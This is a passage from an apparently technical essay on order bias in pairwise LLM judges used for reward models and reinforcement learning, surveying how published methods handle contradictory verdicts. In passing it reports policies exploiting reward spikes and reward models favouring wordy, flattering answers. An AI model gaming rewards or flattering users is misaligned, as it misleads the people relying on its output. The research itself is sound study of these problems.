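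When the judge samples its verdicts, discarding contradictions cancels the order shift out of the remaining labels. This doubles every margin but keeps the margins in the right proportion to each other. However, it also removes a larger share of the close pairs, because the judge contradicts itself more often on them. A dataset that began with equal numbers of the two kinds of pair in the table would end up with only 28% close pairs. A real reward model has to generalise from the pairs it sees, and it would see few examples of the fine distinctions needed to improve a policy that is already good.

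If the judge always writes its most probable letter, close pairs disappear from the training data. The remaining labels are all 1 or 0 and always agree, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, and the gap stops growing only when training ends or some other restraint limits it. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for generated video, argues that training only on pairs with a winner creates spikes in the reward that a policy can exploit. It adds pairs of equally good videos labelled as ties, which keep their scores close.

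This is a reason to keep contradictory pairs with a label of 0.5. But the tied pairs in *SoliReward* contained two good samples, whereas a contradiction may hide a real preference. Averaging the log-odds avoids both losing the pair and mislabelling it, if the judge's probabilities are informative enough to average.

### Rewards from one answer or from two

Once trained, an ordinary reward model scores each answer on its own, so there is no order between answers to affect the score. It still carries any bias it learned from its labels. The same is true of *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a judge that scores single answers but learns from pairwise preference labels. Scoring one answer at a time also doesn't remove every position effect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that strong reward models favour certain positions in a list of options within a text, and warns that training could pass such biases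 on to policies.

A developer can also skip the reward model and use a pairwise judge to reward the policy directly. The order effect then acts at every training step. One advantage is that the developer can keep measuring the effect as the policy's answers change, whereas the labels behind a reward model are fixed once training starts.

When the judge compares every new answer with the same reference answer and always shows the new one first, the kind of reward matters more than the order. If the reward is the judge's log-odds, each answer receives d + b, and GRPO removes b when it subtracts the group's average. If the reward is a win or a loss and b = 2, an answer wins unless it is worse than the reference by more than 2, so the policy can't learn which of the winners is best.

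*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used wins and losses to train a creative-writing model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and the method picks one at random as the reference. Each answer earns 1 if the judge scores it above the reference in every vote and −1 otherwise. The method drops a prompt when the results are too one-sided, which means at least 13 wins or 13 losses in a group of 16. If the answers were equally good, b were 2 and the reference always came second, this rule would drop about 89% of prompts. A strong order effect could therefore make the method discard most of its training data without a visible error.

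Jia and colleagues trained their judge on example judgments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. To balance their judge, they kept only the pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders, which cut 1,000 pairs to 500. The trained judge favoured the second answer, even though the examples contained both orders equally. Its share of first-answer choices drifted to about 50% during reinforcement learning.

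The share of first choices still varied from batch to batch, so they weighted the training signal. If the judge chose the first answer in 60% of a batch, correct verdicts for the first answer got a weight of 0.8 and correct verdicts for the second got 1.2. This steadied the share, but a balanced share can still hide an order effect, as it did for JEV.

*Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026) describes a more direct correction. Its pairwise reward model predicts the difference between two answers, and training penalises the squared gap between that prediction and the negative of the prediction made after swapping them. In the constant-shift model, the predictions for the two orders are d + b and −d + b, so the penalty is (2b)². Because the penalty doesn't depend on d, it doesn't push the judge to exaggerate close preferences, as a reward for consistent verdicts does.

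Most of the other methods use both orders at each step but handle contradictions differently. When Xu and colleagues use their judge for reinforcement learning, they compare each new answer with the policy's most probable answer and average the two hard verdicts, so a contradiction scores half a point. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) split each group into pairs and remove both answers from the update if the verdicts disagree.

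The half-point rule and Cao and colleagues' rule treat middling answers differently. Suppose some answers in a group win in both orders and the rest get contradictory verdicts. The half-point rule scores the rest below average, so training makes them less likely. Under Cao and colleagues' rule, the policy learns nothing from those answers. The policy may also learn less under their rule as training goes on. If its answers to a prompt become more alike, more pairs will be close enough for position to decide the verdict. If every pair gets contradictory verdicts, the prompt drops out of the update.

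In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) average the judge's scores over both orders, which keeps more information than either rule. They generate eight answers per prompt. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, comparing one randomly chosen answer with the other seven in both orders takes 14, and scoring each answer separately takes eight. Their main experiments use separate scores.

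### Evidence from trained policies

Few experiments measure how the order effect changes a trained policy. Published comparisons of ways to handle order usually also change the judge, the training method or both.

Lee and colleagues come closest to testing balanced labels. Their smallest PaLM 2 judge chose the same position in both orders on more than half its pairs and agreed with confident human raters on only 62.7%, compared with 78.0% for the largest. Yet the reward model trained on the smallest judge's labels, averaged over both orders, matched human preferences 66.4% of the time. The test sets differed, but the reward model was plausibly more accurate than its labels, because errors unrelated to the answers tend to average out. People preferred the resulting policy to the untrained one 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the largest judge. That difference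 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

This result fits the prediction that a balanced order effect does limited damage, but it doesn't show what would have happened without averaging. The two judges also differed in general ability.

Lee and colleagues also had the smallest judge score single summaries and used those scores directly as rewards. People preferred the resulting policy 60% of the time over the one trained on the same judge's pairwise labels. They attribute this to using the judge's ratings directly and to its scores not going out of date as the policy changes. Avoiding the judge's severe order effect may also have helped, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

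Xu and colleagues compared policies trained with the same judge and from the same starting model. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the policy trained by DPO after discarding contradictions won 47.1% of comparisons, and the one trained by GRPO with half points won 56.2%. However, GRPO also generates new answers throughout training. Repeating DPO with fresh answers raised its win rate to 52.0%, which suggests that fresh answers explain much of the difference.

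Accuracy on labels is a poor substitute for these tests. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models that matched human preferences 77.9% and 74.2% of the time, and the less accurate one produced the better policy. Jia and colleagues had a similar result. On one set of writing comparisons, their pairwise judge was right 57.5% of the time and their ordinary reward model 64.7%, but the policy they trained from the base model with the ordinary reward model degenerated into gibberish. The gap was much smaller when they started from a model that already wrote well. Human raters preferred the pairwise-trained policy on 28 prompts and the other policy on 18, with 120 ties, and that difference could easily be chance.

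Studies give mixed guidance on whether to discard doubtful labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed pairs whose labels conflicted with a separate reward model's scores and found that DPO policies improved on almost all benchmarks. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), keeping only labels that human annotators were confident about brought modest gains on two measures and a slight loss on a third. Estimating each label's reliability worked better. Neither study filtered pairs by whether the judge's preference changed when the responses were swapped, and a preference can change simply because the responses are close in quality.

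*BiasReducer* (2026) offers a better template for the missing experiment. It corrected a reward model's preference for wordy and flattering answers, then trained the same two policies with the original and corrected rewards. The corrected rewards made the policies' answers less wordy and flattering without a loss of quality. A similar experiment on order effects could use one judge with a known order shift and one set of answer pairs from two sources. Researchers would train separate reward models on labels from a fixed order, a random order, averaged probabilities, averaged log-odds, and only those pairs where the judge picks the same answer in both orders, with the same number of pairs in each set. They would then train a policy on each reward model and have people compare the results. If the argument here is right, the fixed order should produce a policy that imitates whichever source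 the order favoured, while the random order and the averages should differ mainly on prompts where the answers are close.
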